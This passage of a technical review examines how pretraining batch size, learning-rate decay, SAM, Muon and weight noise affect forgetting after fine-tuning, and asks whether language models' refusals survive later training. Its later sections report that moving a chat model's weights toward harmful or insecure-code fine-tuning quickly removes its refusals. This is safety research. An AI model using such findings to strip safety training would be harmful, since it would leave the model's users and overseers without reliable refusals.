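Their comparison of fixed batch sizes is less informative about noise. They tuned the learning rate only for the small batch and scaled it by the square root for the others, which favours the small batch. They also kept Adam's decay constant at 0.95, which may have put the small batch at a disadvantage according to the rule of Marek and colleagues. Total weight decay also differed, because the decay at each step scales with the learning rate. For the largest model, the small-batch run took 32 times as many steps as the large-batch run at less than a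 fifth of the learning rate, so it received about 5.6 times as much weight decay in total. Since Han and colleagues link weight decay to plasticity, the two resulting models might respond differently to fine-tuning even if gradient noise had no effect.

### When pretraining repeats its data

The case for ignoring noise depends on models seeing most data only once, which may become less common. Web text already contains duplicates, developers often repeat high-quality text on purpose, and the supply of such text grows slowly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which a model trains on the same one billion tokens until it stops improving.

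For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes over the training data. All three model sizes did best with about 64 sequences per batch, far fewer than the 512 to 2,048 in several published recipes for models of similar size. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss on unseen text fell from 3.124 with 512 sequences to 2.977 with 64. The smaller batch also raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20. Min found the same result on three separately sampled sets of text, with the loss varying by only a few thousandths.

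Late in training, the run with batches of 512 sequences had a lower training loss than the run with batches of 64 but a higher loss on unseen text. It was overfitting, and Min suggests that the noise of smaller batches helps prevent this. Other protections against overfitting seemed to reduce the need for small batches. When Min packed the documents into new sequences on every pass and changed how the model handled its word embeddings, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128.

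But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with a batch size of 16 overfitted more than the one trained with 64, even though smaller batches are noisier. Min attributes this to the larger number of steps. In repeated-data training, a smaller batch thus seems to add noise that protects against overfitting, but also to give the model more opportunity to memorize. Min also tried adding artificial noise to large batches, which could have separated the two effects, but training was unstable.

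Batch size can also affect how much a model memorizes word for word. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared one-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens with batches of 0.5 to 2 million tokens. Larger batches led to more verbatim recall, mainly of passages that the model had seen more than 32 times. The paper attributes the lower recall with smaller batches to their extra update steps. Here too, the number of steps changed along with the noise, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

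### Fine-tuning after a change in batch size

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest published test of how pretraining batch size affects behaviour after fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, with three batch sizes. They kept the number of passes over the data fixed, tuned the learning rate for each batch size and then fine-tuned the models to classify sentences.

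| Pretraining batch (sequences) | Steps | Peak learning rate | Accuracy on logical inference (%) | Accuracy on sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| 2,000 | 125,000 | 0.0007 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| 8,000 | 31,000 | 0.001 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

A roughly 32-fold change in batch size moved accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, with no steady trend. This suggests that batch size had little effect on how well the model learned a new task. The result is weaker evidence about noise, because retuning raised the learning rate tenfold between the smallest and largest batches. In the simplified theory of Adam, jitter depends on the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size. By that measure, the higher learning rate more than offset the larger batch, and peak jitter was about 1.8 times as high in the largest-batch run as in the smallest-batch run.

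Other work on BERT found similar results. *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced an optimizer called LAMB and raised the batch size to about 32,000 sequences without harming performance. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) then showed that ordinary Adam could match it. At that batch size, Adam reached a pretraining loss of 1.277 and LAMB 1.342, but their scores after fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension test were nearly equal, at 91.58 and 91.48. The paper warns against judging pretraining optimizers by scores after fine-tuning. Such scores may also be too coarse to reveal small differences between base models.

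The amount of training seems to matter more than optimizer noise. In *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024), researchers pretrained speech models with many batch sizes and fine-tuned them to transcribe speech. The error rate depended mostly on the total amount of audio used in pretraining (batch size times number of steps). For small language models, *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) found that cutting the number of steps hurt performance on later tasks more than cutting the batch size.

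None of these studies tested whether further fine-tuning made the models forget what they had learned. No published experiment appears to have varied the pretraining batch size and then measured how readily a model learns to refuse, how well its refusals survive benign fine-tuning, or how hard they are to remove. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that smaller batches during fine-tuning, as opposed to pretraining, usually lead to equal or better learning without extra forgetting.

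If two base models have seen the same data, mostly once, and have reached similar losses after annealing, their pretraining batch sizes probably make little difference to how readily they learn to refuse. BERT's fine-tuning scores barely changed with batch size, and the golden-path experiments suggest that models' predictions converge once their noise levels match. Any small effect would also be hard to separate from the variation between random seeds that Cao and colleagues found.

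These experiments give less basis for predictions about keeping or removing refusals. Both depend on how the model responds when its weights change, which the experiments did not measure. An effect is most plausible in models trained on heavily repeated data, where batch size already changes how much they overfit and memorize. Even in these models, a difference in refusal could come from the number of steps or weight decay instead of gradient noise.

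## Experiments that change the learning rate and its final decay

Changing the learning rate during pretraining has had clearer effects on fine-tuned models than changing the batch size. Models pretrained at a higher rate, or for less time at a low one, often start fine-tuning with a worse loss but end with better average scores or less forgetting. However, the learning rate does much more than amplify noise, and none of these experiments measured refusal.

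### Pretraining without a final decay

Yano and colleagues pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on at least 350 billion tokens of educational web text. At each size, one run warmed up briefly and then kept its learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ until the end. Six other runs lowered the rate to either zero or 10 per cent of the peak, following a cosine curve, a straight line, or a WSD schedule that began its decay in the last quarter of training. All seven runs used the same batch size.

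The researchers then fine-tuned every model on Tülu 3, a public collection of instruction-following examples. They tried the same range of fine-tuning learning rates on each model and kept the rate that scored best on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. In this version of the test, a larger language model judged whether each answer was better than one from a lightly fine-tuned reference model. The final score was the average of the scores on AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

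Two further sets of runs added a mid-training stage, in which the learning rate either stayed constant or fell to zero, and four more tests after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues also pretrained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the compute-optimal amount for its size. The table compares the model trained at a constant rate throughout with the best decayed model on each measure. A positive number means the constant-rate model had a higher (worse) loss or a higher (better) score.

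| Setting | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

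The gaps after fine-tuning are small, and because the paper gives only one result per schedule, it is hard to tell how much the scores vary by chance. But a constant rate came first in all six settings, which is more convincing than any single gap. Each setting compared seven or eight schedules, so this would be very unlikely if the schedule made no difference.

### Old skills and new ones

In the first comparison of one-billion-parameter models, nearly all of the constant-rate model's advantage in average score came from TruthfulQA, where it scored 43.4 and the best decayed model overall scored 41.9. Their AlpacaEval scores were almost equal, and the constant-rate model did slightly worse on MMLU.

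The constant-rate model in that comparison did best with a fine-tuning learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times the best rate for the decayed models. But after mid-training, the larger constant-rate model did best with a rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the rate chosen for the decayed model with the highest average.

These differences matter because the fine-tuning learning rate itself affects forgetting. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* when they fine-tuned four released one-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues for training helpful and harmless assistants. Among runs that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had drifted further from those of the base model.

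Their explanation is that drift grows roughly in proportion to step size, while the reduction in loss has diminishing returns. Suppose a step of size α causes a drift of α and lowers the loss by 2α − α². A step of 0.1 then causes 0.53 units of drift for each unit of loss removed, while a step of 0.5 causes 0.67. Learning the same amount in larger steps therefore disturbs the model more.

This suggests that the constant-rate model in the first comparison did well despite a fine-tuning rate that should have made it forget more. After mid-training, the larger constant-rate model may have benefited from its very low fine-tuning rate.

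Two of the eight-billion-parameter models avoid this problem. Both were pretrained at a constant learning rate and did best with a fine-tuning rate of 10⁻⁶, but during mid-training the rate stayed constant for one and fell to zero for the other. Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate model scored 52.8 on school mathematics problems and the decayed model scored 53.9. Afterwards, they scored 54.7 and 34.5. The prompts before and after fine-tuning differed, so the gap between the models is more informative than the change in either score.

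However, the decayed model scored higher on AlpacaEval (68.6 to 64.1) and slightly higher on TruthfulQA and MMLU. Without the mathematics test, its average would also have been higher. The constant rate seems to have protected a skill the model already had, without making it better at following instructions. But in the earlier comparison without mid-training, the larger constant-rate model led on AlpacaEval by 1.1 points, so the effect on learning new behaviour remains unclear.

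Yano and colleagues attribute the overall advantage to flatness. Their one-billion-parameter models that were sharper after pretraining tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709. But with only seven models, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.95 to +0.09, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

### Higher peaks and shorter annealing

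Watts and colleagues measured forgetting more directly. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, varying the peak learning rate or the length of annealing. They then fine-tuned each base model many times, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and recorded the loss on both the new task and pretraining text. The best combinations of these two losses form the model's learning-forgetting tradeoff. With it, they could compare how much base models forget when they learn a new task equally well.

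In the first sweep, the peak learning rate ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. A peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ gave the lowest pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning on code, the tradeoff kept improving up to the highest rate, ten times as large. This held for both cosine and WSD schedules. A developer who chose the rate by pretraining loss alone would have picked a model that forgets more than necessary.

The second sweep varied how long a WSD schedule took to lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. Annealing over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing over the last 5 per cent, the shortest period in the sweep, gave the best tradeoff. The results were similar on other fine-tuning datasets.

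Watts and colleagues also tested whether flatness could explain the benefit of higher peak learning rates. They fine-tuned the models at a single learning rate and measured directional sharpness, the curvature along the direction in which the weights had moved. Directional sharpness fell steadily as the pretraining peak rose. The forgetting formula usually predicted more damage than occurred, so it works as a rough upper bound, and its predictions were closest for models with high peak rates. This experiment gives better evidence than the correlation found by Yano and colleagues, because Watts and colleagues measured curvature in the direction that matters for forgetting.

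These two sweeps used only one small model size and a very high ratio of tokens to parameters. Yano and colleagues extended the evidence on annealing to 8 billion parameters, but used a single peak learning rate and did not measure how much the pretraining loss rose during fine-tuning.

### Rounding weights instead of fine-tuning them

Quantization is another way to test how easily a model is damaged. It stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory, but the weights change slightly. The model learns nothing new when it is quantized, so researchers can measure the damage without matching how much different models have learned.

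*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured the relative increase in loss after rounding checkpoints from six families of released models to 3 or 4 bits. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, this increase stayed fairly steady for most of the roughly 10 trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate, then grew sharply as the learning rate decayed.

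To separate the effect of decay from that of longer training, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and, in separate runs, lowered the rate at six points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. All six decayed models had about the same quantization error, although the longest run had seen about eight times as much data as the shortest. This suggests that decay is the main cause of the increase in error.

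Runs with peak learning rates of 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³ reached similar losses before quantization, but the higher-rate model lost less performance when its weights were rounded to low precision. The researchers found the same pattern across four peak rates in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

Their curvature measurements fit these results. While the learning rate was constant, only the largest curvature rose, and only early on. During decay, curvature rose in every direction they measured. They also considered whether the gradient's growth near the end of training caused the damage, but an optimizer that limited this growth left the quantization error almost unchanged.

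### Noise, curvature or distance

Each controlled comparison kept the batch size fixed, so changing the learning rate changed the optimizer's response to gradient noise, along with the ceiling on curvature, how far the weights could move and the strength of weight decay. In the sweep by Watts and colleagues, the highest peak learning rate was ten times the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. That cut the curvature ceiling to a tenth and the K2 Team's weight-decay timescale from about 4.6 per cent of the run to 0.46 per cent. Any of these changes could affect forgetting, and no run isolated one from the others.

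Some results narrow down why constant-rate models are more robust. One possibility is that their weights are still jittering when pretraining stops. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested a closely related idea by averaging five recent copies of a constant-rate model's weights to reduce the jitter. At full precision, the averaged model was better than the unaveraged constant-rate model but worse than the decayed ones. After rounding to 3 bits, it had a lower loss than all the decayed models.

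Removing jitter therefore does not necessarily make a model fragile. Averaging and decay both reduce jitter, but the averaged weights also lay in a flatter region than the decayed ones. This suggests that the low learning rate, rather than the loss of jitter, is why decay makes models easier to damage.

The annealing sweep by Watts and colleagues supports the same conclusion. All their WSD schedules lowered the rate to the same tenth of its peak, so the runs probably ended with similar amounts of jitter. Yet the models that annealed for longer forgot more. Annealing over 20 per cent of the run instead of 5 per cent added about 110,000 steps of decay, which may have given the weights more time to move into sharper regions.

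Jitter left over from pretraining may not last through fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues lowered the fine-tuning learning rate to zero in every run, so even the models pretrained at a constant rate went through a form of annealing. The advantage that remained after fine-tuning is more likely to come from where pretraining left the weights than from jitter.

In the small models, quantization moved the weights further when the pretraining learning rate had been higher, but the loss rose less, so distance doesn't explain these results either. Lower curvature must have more than offset the larger movement. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also varied weight decay separately from the learning rate. Stronger weight decay reduced quantization error but had a smaller effect than the learning rate.

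Noise earlier in pretraining could still have pushed the models towards flatter regions. The averaging experiment can't rule this out, because the copies came from a run that had been noisy throughout. A more direct test would keep the learning rate constant at the end of pretraining and reduce the noise by raising the batch size. None of these studies ran that test. For now, the learning rate itself seems the more likely cause, since it can limit curvature even without noise and the batch-size experiments found little lasting effect from noise alone.

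### From general skills to refusal

Neither Yano and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues measured how often their models refused harmful requests, or tried to remove refusals by adversarial fine-tuning. TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval scores can't replace these tests, because a model that avoids common misconceptions can still explain how to rob a bank, and a model that is better at following instructions may even be more willing to follow harmful ones.

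Rofin and colleagues came closer to safety fine-tuning, because their dialogues included examples meant to make assistants harmless. But they measured only how well the models fitted this data and kept their general abilities. A lower training loss on such dialogues does not show that a model will refuse new harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

The results on forgetting mostly concern skills from pretraining, not refusals that a model learns later. Refusals could be more durable in a flatter base model if, after safety fine-tuning, small weight changes also had little effect on them. Testing this would require measurements after safety fine-tuning, but these studies measured curvature after pretraining.

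Preference learning or reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning could also strengthen or erase the effect of the pretraining schedule. Yano and colleagues leave these later stages to future work, and Watts and colleagues list both methods among their open questions.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that SmolLM3's quantization error rose during mid-training, then fell during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference learning. Post-training may therefore undo some of the fragility a model acquires earlier. But SmolLM3 followed only one pretraining schedule, so this result can't show whether post-training makes models with different schedules more alike.

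## Experiments with sharpness-aware training, Muon and injected noise

Changing the learning rate alters jitter, curvature and weight decay together, so it is hard to tell which of them protects a model from forgetting. Some researchers have instead kept the batch size fixed and changed the model's flatness, the optimizer's update rule or the noise in the weights. Their results suggest that a base model can forget much less at the same batch size, and that flatness explains at least part of the difference. Adding noise to the weights can also reduce forgetting, but it works differently from the noise of small batches.

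### A step uphill before each update

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, calculates two gradients for every update. It first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates a new gradient at this worse point, returns to the original weights and applies the new gradient there. If g is the batch gradient, θ the weights and η the learning rate, the two steps are

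ε = ρ × g(θ) / (length of g(θ)), then θ ← θ − η × g(θ + ε).

In practice, developers usually pass the second gradient to an optimizer such as AdamW instead of applying it directly.

The valley with loss c(y) + h(y)x²/2 shows why this favours flat regions. If most of the gradient points across the valley, the uphill step moves x a distance ρ further from the valley floor. The gradient along the valley then includes h′(y)(|x| + ρ)²/2. Even when x is much smaller than ρ, this term is about h′(y)ρ²/2 and pushes the weights towards lower curvature. Gradient noise can produce a similar push as a side effect, but with SAM the developer sets the push's strength directly through ρ.

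Batch size still affects what SAM does. In theory, SAM lowers the average curvature when each batch has one example, and the largest curvature when each batch contains all the data. Watts and colleagues used batches of 256 sequences and expected their version to lower mainly the average.

### Forgetting at equal learning and equal loss

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, using either AdamW alone or AdamW with SAM. They tuned the learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which gave AdamW an advantage. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets covering code, two kinds of mathematics, instruction following and music.

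The largest reported difference came from a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of computer code. When the AdamW and SAM versions had learned the code equally well, the loss on pretraining text had risen by about 0.5 for AdamW and 0.1 for SAM. SAM's benefit grew with the amount of pretraining data. It was smallest for Tülu 3, probably because these instruction-following examples resemble the pretraining text more than the other datasets do. Tülu 3 is also the closest of the five datasets to safety fine-tuning, so the result for code may be a poor guide to SAM's effect there.

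SAM usually reaches a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss than AdamW on the same data, so a SAM model might forget less only because it resembles an AdamW model that stopped training early. To test this, the researchers compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss. For each checkpoint, they chose the run that forgot least among the fine-tuning runs that reached a set loss on the new task. SAM models still forgot less. On three of the datasets, AdamW models began to forget more once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

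The SAM models also degraded less when the researchers changed their weights without further training. Rounding the weights to 4 bits after long pretraining raised the loss only a third to a half as much as it did with AdamW. Adding random noise to the weights did less damage too.

SAM calculates two gradients, which roughly doubles the compute needed for each step. Watts and colleagues therefore also tried using it only during annealing, the last 10 per cent of pretraining, when the learning rate was falling. This added about 10 per cent to the compute and kept much of the benefit. The result fits the earlier evidence that models become fragile mainly during annealing.

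### Mid-training a larger model with SAM

The same group then took OLMo-2-1B, a released one-billion-parameter model that had seen 4 trillion tokens, and trained two copies on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. One copy used AdamW and the other used SAM. On ten general benchmarks, the AdamW model averaged 43.2 and the SAM model averaged 42.9.

When both models were fine-tuned to equal loss on the new task, the SAM model's benchmark score fell less than the AdamW model's. The drop was 31 per cent smaller with MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, 22 per cent smaller with StackMathQA and 35 per cent smaller with Tülu 3. The researchers measured both drops from the AdamW model's score of 43.2, which slightly disadvantages SAM. They describe SAM as more robust on all four fine-tuning datasets in their account of the experiment, but report no improvement on MusicPile, the music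 dataset, in their conclusion. The paper's tables contain no scores after fine-tuning that could resolve this contradiction.

The Tülu 3 result is encouraging for safety fine-tuning because it comes from a larger model and more realistic training. But each optimizer had only one mid-training run, and the experiment measured general skills after instruction tuning, not refusals.

Rounding to 4 bits lowered the average score to 38.9 for AdamW and 40.6 for SAM, so SAM cut the damage by 40 per cent. Most of that difference came from one school mathematics test, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. Across the other nine tests, SAM cut the damage by about 17 per cent. Yano and colleagues also found their largest difference on school mathematics when they compared mid-training with and without learning-rate decay. Multi-step calculation may be especially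 easy to damage, since one wrong step can spoil the whole answer.

### How well curvature predicts forgetting

Watts and colleagues also checked how well flatness explains these results. For each fine-tuning run on code, they compared the actual loss on pretraining text with the prediction of the forgetting formula, which multiplies directional sharpness by half the squared distance moved. The predictions were close after short pretraining but too high after long pretraining, and they were more accurate for SAM than for AdamW.

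The formula therefore works better for ranking models than for estimating how much they will forget. If it overestimates forgetting more for AdamW models than for SAM models, it exaggerates SAM's advantage. This problem is most serious after long pretraining, when the measured advantage is largest.

Directional sharpness rose during pretraining, but more slowly with SAM. The researchers conclude that SAM models forget less because they are flatter in the direction of fine-tuning, not because their weights move less. They measured this at a single fine-tuning learning rate, so the models may have learned different amounts. Directional sharpness also depends on both the base model and how it is fine-tuned, so another task could give a different result.

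Even so, the SAM experiments are better evidence for the role of flatness than the learning-rate sweeps are. With batch size and learning rate unchanged, adding SAM, which is designed to reduce curvature, led to both lower curvature and less forgetting, so evidently a base model can be made flatter without noisier batches.

### Muon and the amount of pretraining data

Muon is a newer optimizer that developers have used to pretrain large models such as Kimi K2. It usually reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW for the same computation. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage lasts through fine-tuning.

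AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, while Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole. A gradient matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength known as a singular value. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths equal. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the strongest pattern as along the weakest, while Muon moves them equally far along all three. In practice, Muon does this to a running average of the gradients, using a fast approximation that makes the strengths only roughly equal. When a model is trained with Muon, AdamW still updates some parts of it, including the word embeddings and the output layer.

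Both optimizers used batches of about one million tokens, so the gradient noise would be the same at the same weights, although the optimizers turn it into different weight updates. Muon may pass more of the noise on to the weights because it amplifies weak patterns that could be mostly noise.

The study included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, with models of 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every model size and amount of data. Muon usually also had the better learning-forgetting tradeoff when pretraining was short, but AdamW had the better one with more data. The table gives the smallest number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which AdamW had the better tradeoff.

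| Model size (parameters) | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Developers often train small models on far more than the compute-optimal amount of about 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo-2-1B, for example, was trained on thousands. If the trend continues, AdamW would have the better tradeoff in most models that people use, but the study did not test models above 600 million parameters. A small experiment could have missed the reversal, because a comparison of 60-million-parameter models at 20 tokens per parameter would not have favoured AdamW on any of the four datasets.

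Li and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The reversal remained when they included base models pretrained at higher learning rates, so it doesn't depend on choosing the base model with the lowest pretraining loss. They also fine-tuned Muon models with both optimizers and found little difference, so an optimizer mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning is probably not the cause. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data reduced forgetting and sometimes delayed the reversal, but AdamW still did better after enough pretraining.

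### Margins between right and wrong answers

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, rather than by curvature. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong score, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the gap is 10, raising the standard deviation from 2 to 4 lowers the ratio from 5 to 2.5, and more wrong tokens have scores close to the correct one.

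A higher ratio makes predictions harder to disturb. Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ changes every score. If m is the gap and s the standard deviation of the wrong scores, the average share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

m² / (m² + s² + 2σ²).

For σ = 2, the guaranteed share is 89 per cent in the first example and 81 per cent in the second. The guarantee is weak because there are about 100,000 possible tokens, and the top prediction changes if even one wrong token overtakes the correct one.

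To explain why more data might favour AdamW, the researchers studied a much simpler system. A single matrix stores pairs of random vectors, which stand for facts, and the amount of data is the number of facts per dimension, γ. After one update from zero, they compared the ratio for plain gradient descent with the ratio for Muon. For large γ, the first divided by the second is approximately

(3π/8) × (1 − 0.9/γ).

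This value rises towards 1.18 as γ grows. In simulations, gradient descent overtook Muon at about five facts per dimension, and the same trend appeared after 10,000 updates.

Every update in this theory uses all the facts at once, so there is no gradient noise. An optimizer's update rule alone can therefore change how robust the stored facts are. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, not AdamW. In the simulation, a simplified first step of AdamW also gained on Muon as γ grew, but its ratio was still only 0.93 of Muon's at 64 facts per dimension, the largest number tested.

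The language models showed a similar pattern, with a higher ratio for Muon after short pretraining and for AdamW after long pretraining. The ratios did not always cross at the same point as the learning-forgetting tradeoffs, which is expected because the tradeoff also depends on each model's starting loss.

Flatness could still be part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the loss rose more in Muon models at every model size and with every amount of data. This was true even after short pretraining, when Muon had the higher margin-to-spread ratio, so the ratio can't fully explain how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights.

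A simpler explanation also fits the data. Muon models may always be more fragile, but after short pretraining their lower starting loss makes up for it. As pretraining gets longer, the difference in fragility grows. Muon's loss advantage also shrinks as models get larger, which would explain why AdamW overtakes it sooner in larger models.

### Adding noise to the weights on purpose

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, trained a model to withstand random changes to its weights. For each example in a batch, their Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO) adds to every weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It calculates the gradient at these altered weights, then removes the random changes. An ordinary optimizer then uses the batch's combined gradients to update the original weights. Unlike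 SAM, GO needs only one gradient calculation per example.

GO lowers the average loss in a cloud of points around the current weights. Close to the weights, a second-order approximation gives this average as

L(θ) + ½σ² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions).

GO therefore penalizes sharpness directly. Gradient noise can also favour flat regions. In the valley, GO adds a penalty of ½σ²h(y), while gradient noise adds (ηs²/4B) ln h(y). Halving the curvature from 20 to 10 reduces GO's penalty ten times as much as halving it from 2 to 1, but reduces the penalty from gradient noise by the same amount in both cases.

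A benefit from GO is not evidence that smaller batches would help, because the two kinds of noise differ. GO moves the weights equally far in all directions, whereas the jitter from small batches is smaller in steep directions. Unlike that jitter, GO's noise also stays the same when developers raise the batch size or anneal the learning rate.

Chen and colleagues pretrained two versions of a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text, one with AdamW and one with GO at σ = 0.01. They then fine-tuned both with AdamW on Alpaca, a set of instruction-following examples. The loss on web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the AdamW version and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the GO version. This increase, which measures forgetting, was about a quarter smaller with GO. Both versions learned the new examples at nearly the same rate.

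### Random noise and fine-tuning are different tests

In a shorter experiment, Chen and colleagues compared GO with SAM and with continuous dropout, which multiplies the model's internal signals by random factors during training. They measured the loss on web text after adding random noise to the weights and after fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text. The table shows some of the results, and its column headings give the typical change to each weight.

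| Pretraining method | Before any change | Random noise, 0.02 | Fine-tuning, 0.0001 | Fine-tuning, 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 4.90 | 8.16 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.0 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 7.21 |
| Continuous dropout, σ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 6.73 | 9.91 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 6.07 |

The paper argues that damage from random noise is an upper bound on damage from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. These figures don't support that claim when both change the weights by the same amount. For the AdamW model, fine-tuning did more damage than random noise that changed the weights 200 times as much. Most random directions are fairly flat, while fine-tuning can follow one of the few sharp ones.

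Resistance to random noise doesn't reliably predict resistance to fine-tuning either. The dropout model withstood random noise better than the AdamW and SAM models but forgot the most on C4. GO forgot less than SAM after large changes but more after small ones. The small changes are more relevant in practice, because models with losses of 6 or more have lost much of their ability to predict text. Guessing every token at random would give a loss of about 10.8.

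The comparison also matches the models on distance moved, not on how well they learned C4. The tests by Watts and colleagues are more informative here because they compared forgetting when the models had learned equally well.

### Basins in models that refuse

The study of GO also includes safety scores, but only for chat models released by other developers. Chen and colleagues shifted the weights of these models in random directions and tested them on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and on general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance from the original weights and then collapsed. They call the stable region a basin.

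In the 7B chat version of Qwen2.5, the safety score stayed perfect until the typical change to each weight reached 0.001. The safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin in the Qwen and Llama models, but much narrower than it in a Mistral model. The three models differ in their data, training and design, so pretraining noise is one of many possible causes of this difference.

The bottom of a basin looks flat partly because of how the tests count answers. A refusal scores the same whether the model was almost certain to refuse or only slightly more likely to refuse than comply. Performance changed smoothly under a measure based on probabilities. A model can therefore move closer to giving harmful answers while its safety score stays perfect.

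Chen and colleagues also derived a limit on how far fine-tuning can lower a score. It applies to the average score over random weight noise with standard deviation σ. If this average is p before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance D, the new average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the Qwen model, σ is 0.003 and p is at least 0.9. The guaranteed score is then 0.61 after a distance of 0.003 and 0.24 after 0.006.

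Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further. One pass through Alpaca moved the Qwen model's weights a distance of 3.14, at which the guaranteed safety score is practically zero. To guarantee a score of even 0.5, σ would have to be about 800 times as large. The guarantee is so weak because it has to hold for the worst direction. Random noise with σ = 0.003 moves the weights a distance of about 250, yet the safety score stays high.

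Fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights in a much more damaging direction. When Chen and colleagues moved the Qwen model's weights in the direction produced by ten steps of such training, its refusals collapsed quickly while its other scores held up. Similarly, the model became unsafe much sooner when they moved its weights in a direction derived from code with hidden security flaws than in one derived from secure code, although its general knowledge was equally stable in both cases.

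The paper suggests that wider basins would make adversarial fine-tuning harder, but does not test this on a model pretrained with GO. Since the GO model learned Alpaca about as easily as the AdamW model did, it might also learn to comply with harmful requests just as easily while losing fewer of its general skills.

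## What released checkpoints show as pretraining gets longer

Pretraining new models to compare batch sizes, learning rates or optimizers is expensive, so most experiments so far have used small models. It is cheaper to use checkpoints, the copies of the weights that some developers save during pretraining and publish, by giving early and late ones the same fine-tuning and comparing the results. Studies that did this suggest that small models become easier to damage after very long pretraining, and may also lose safety training sooner. However, none of these studies deliberately varied gradient noise.

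### The trouble with comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints from one run share their architecture and starting weights, and usually their batch size. Later checkpoints have trained on more data, taken more steps and accumulated more random errors from gradient noise, and their learning rate has usually fallen. Between its checkpoints at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, the one-billion-parameter OLMo-1B took about 177,000 more steps with batches of about 4 million tokens, while its learning rate kept falling. If the later checkpoint behaves differently after fine-tuning, any of these changes could be responsible.

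### Overtraining in OLMo-1B

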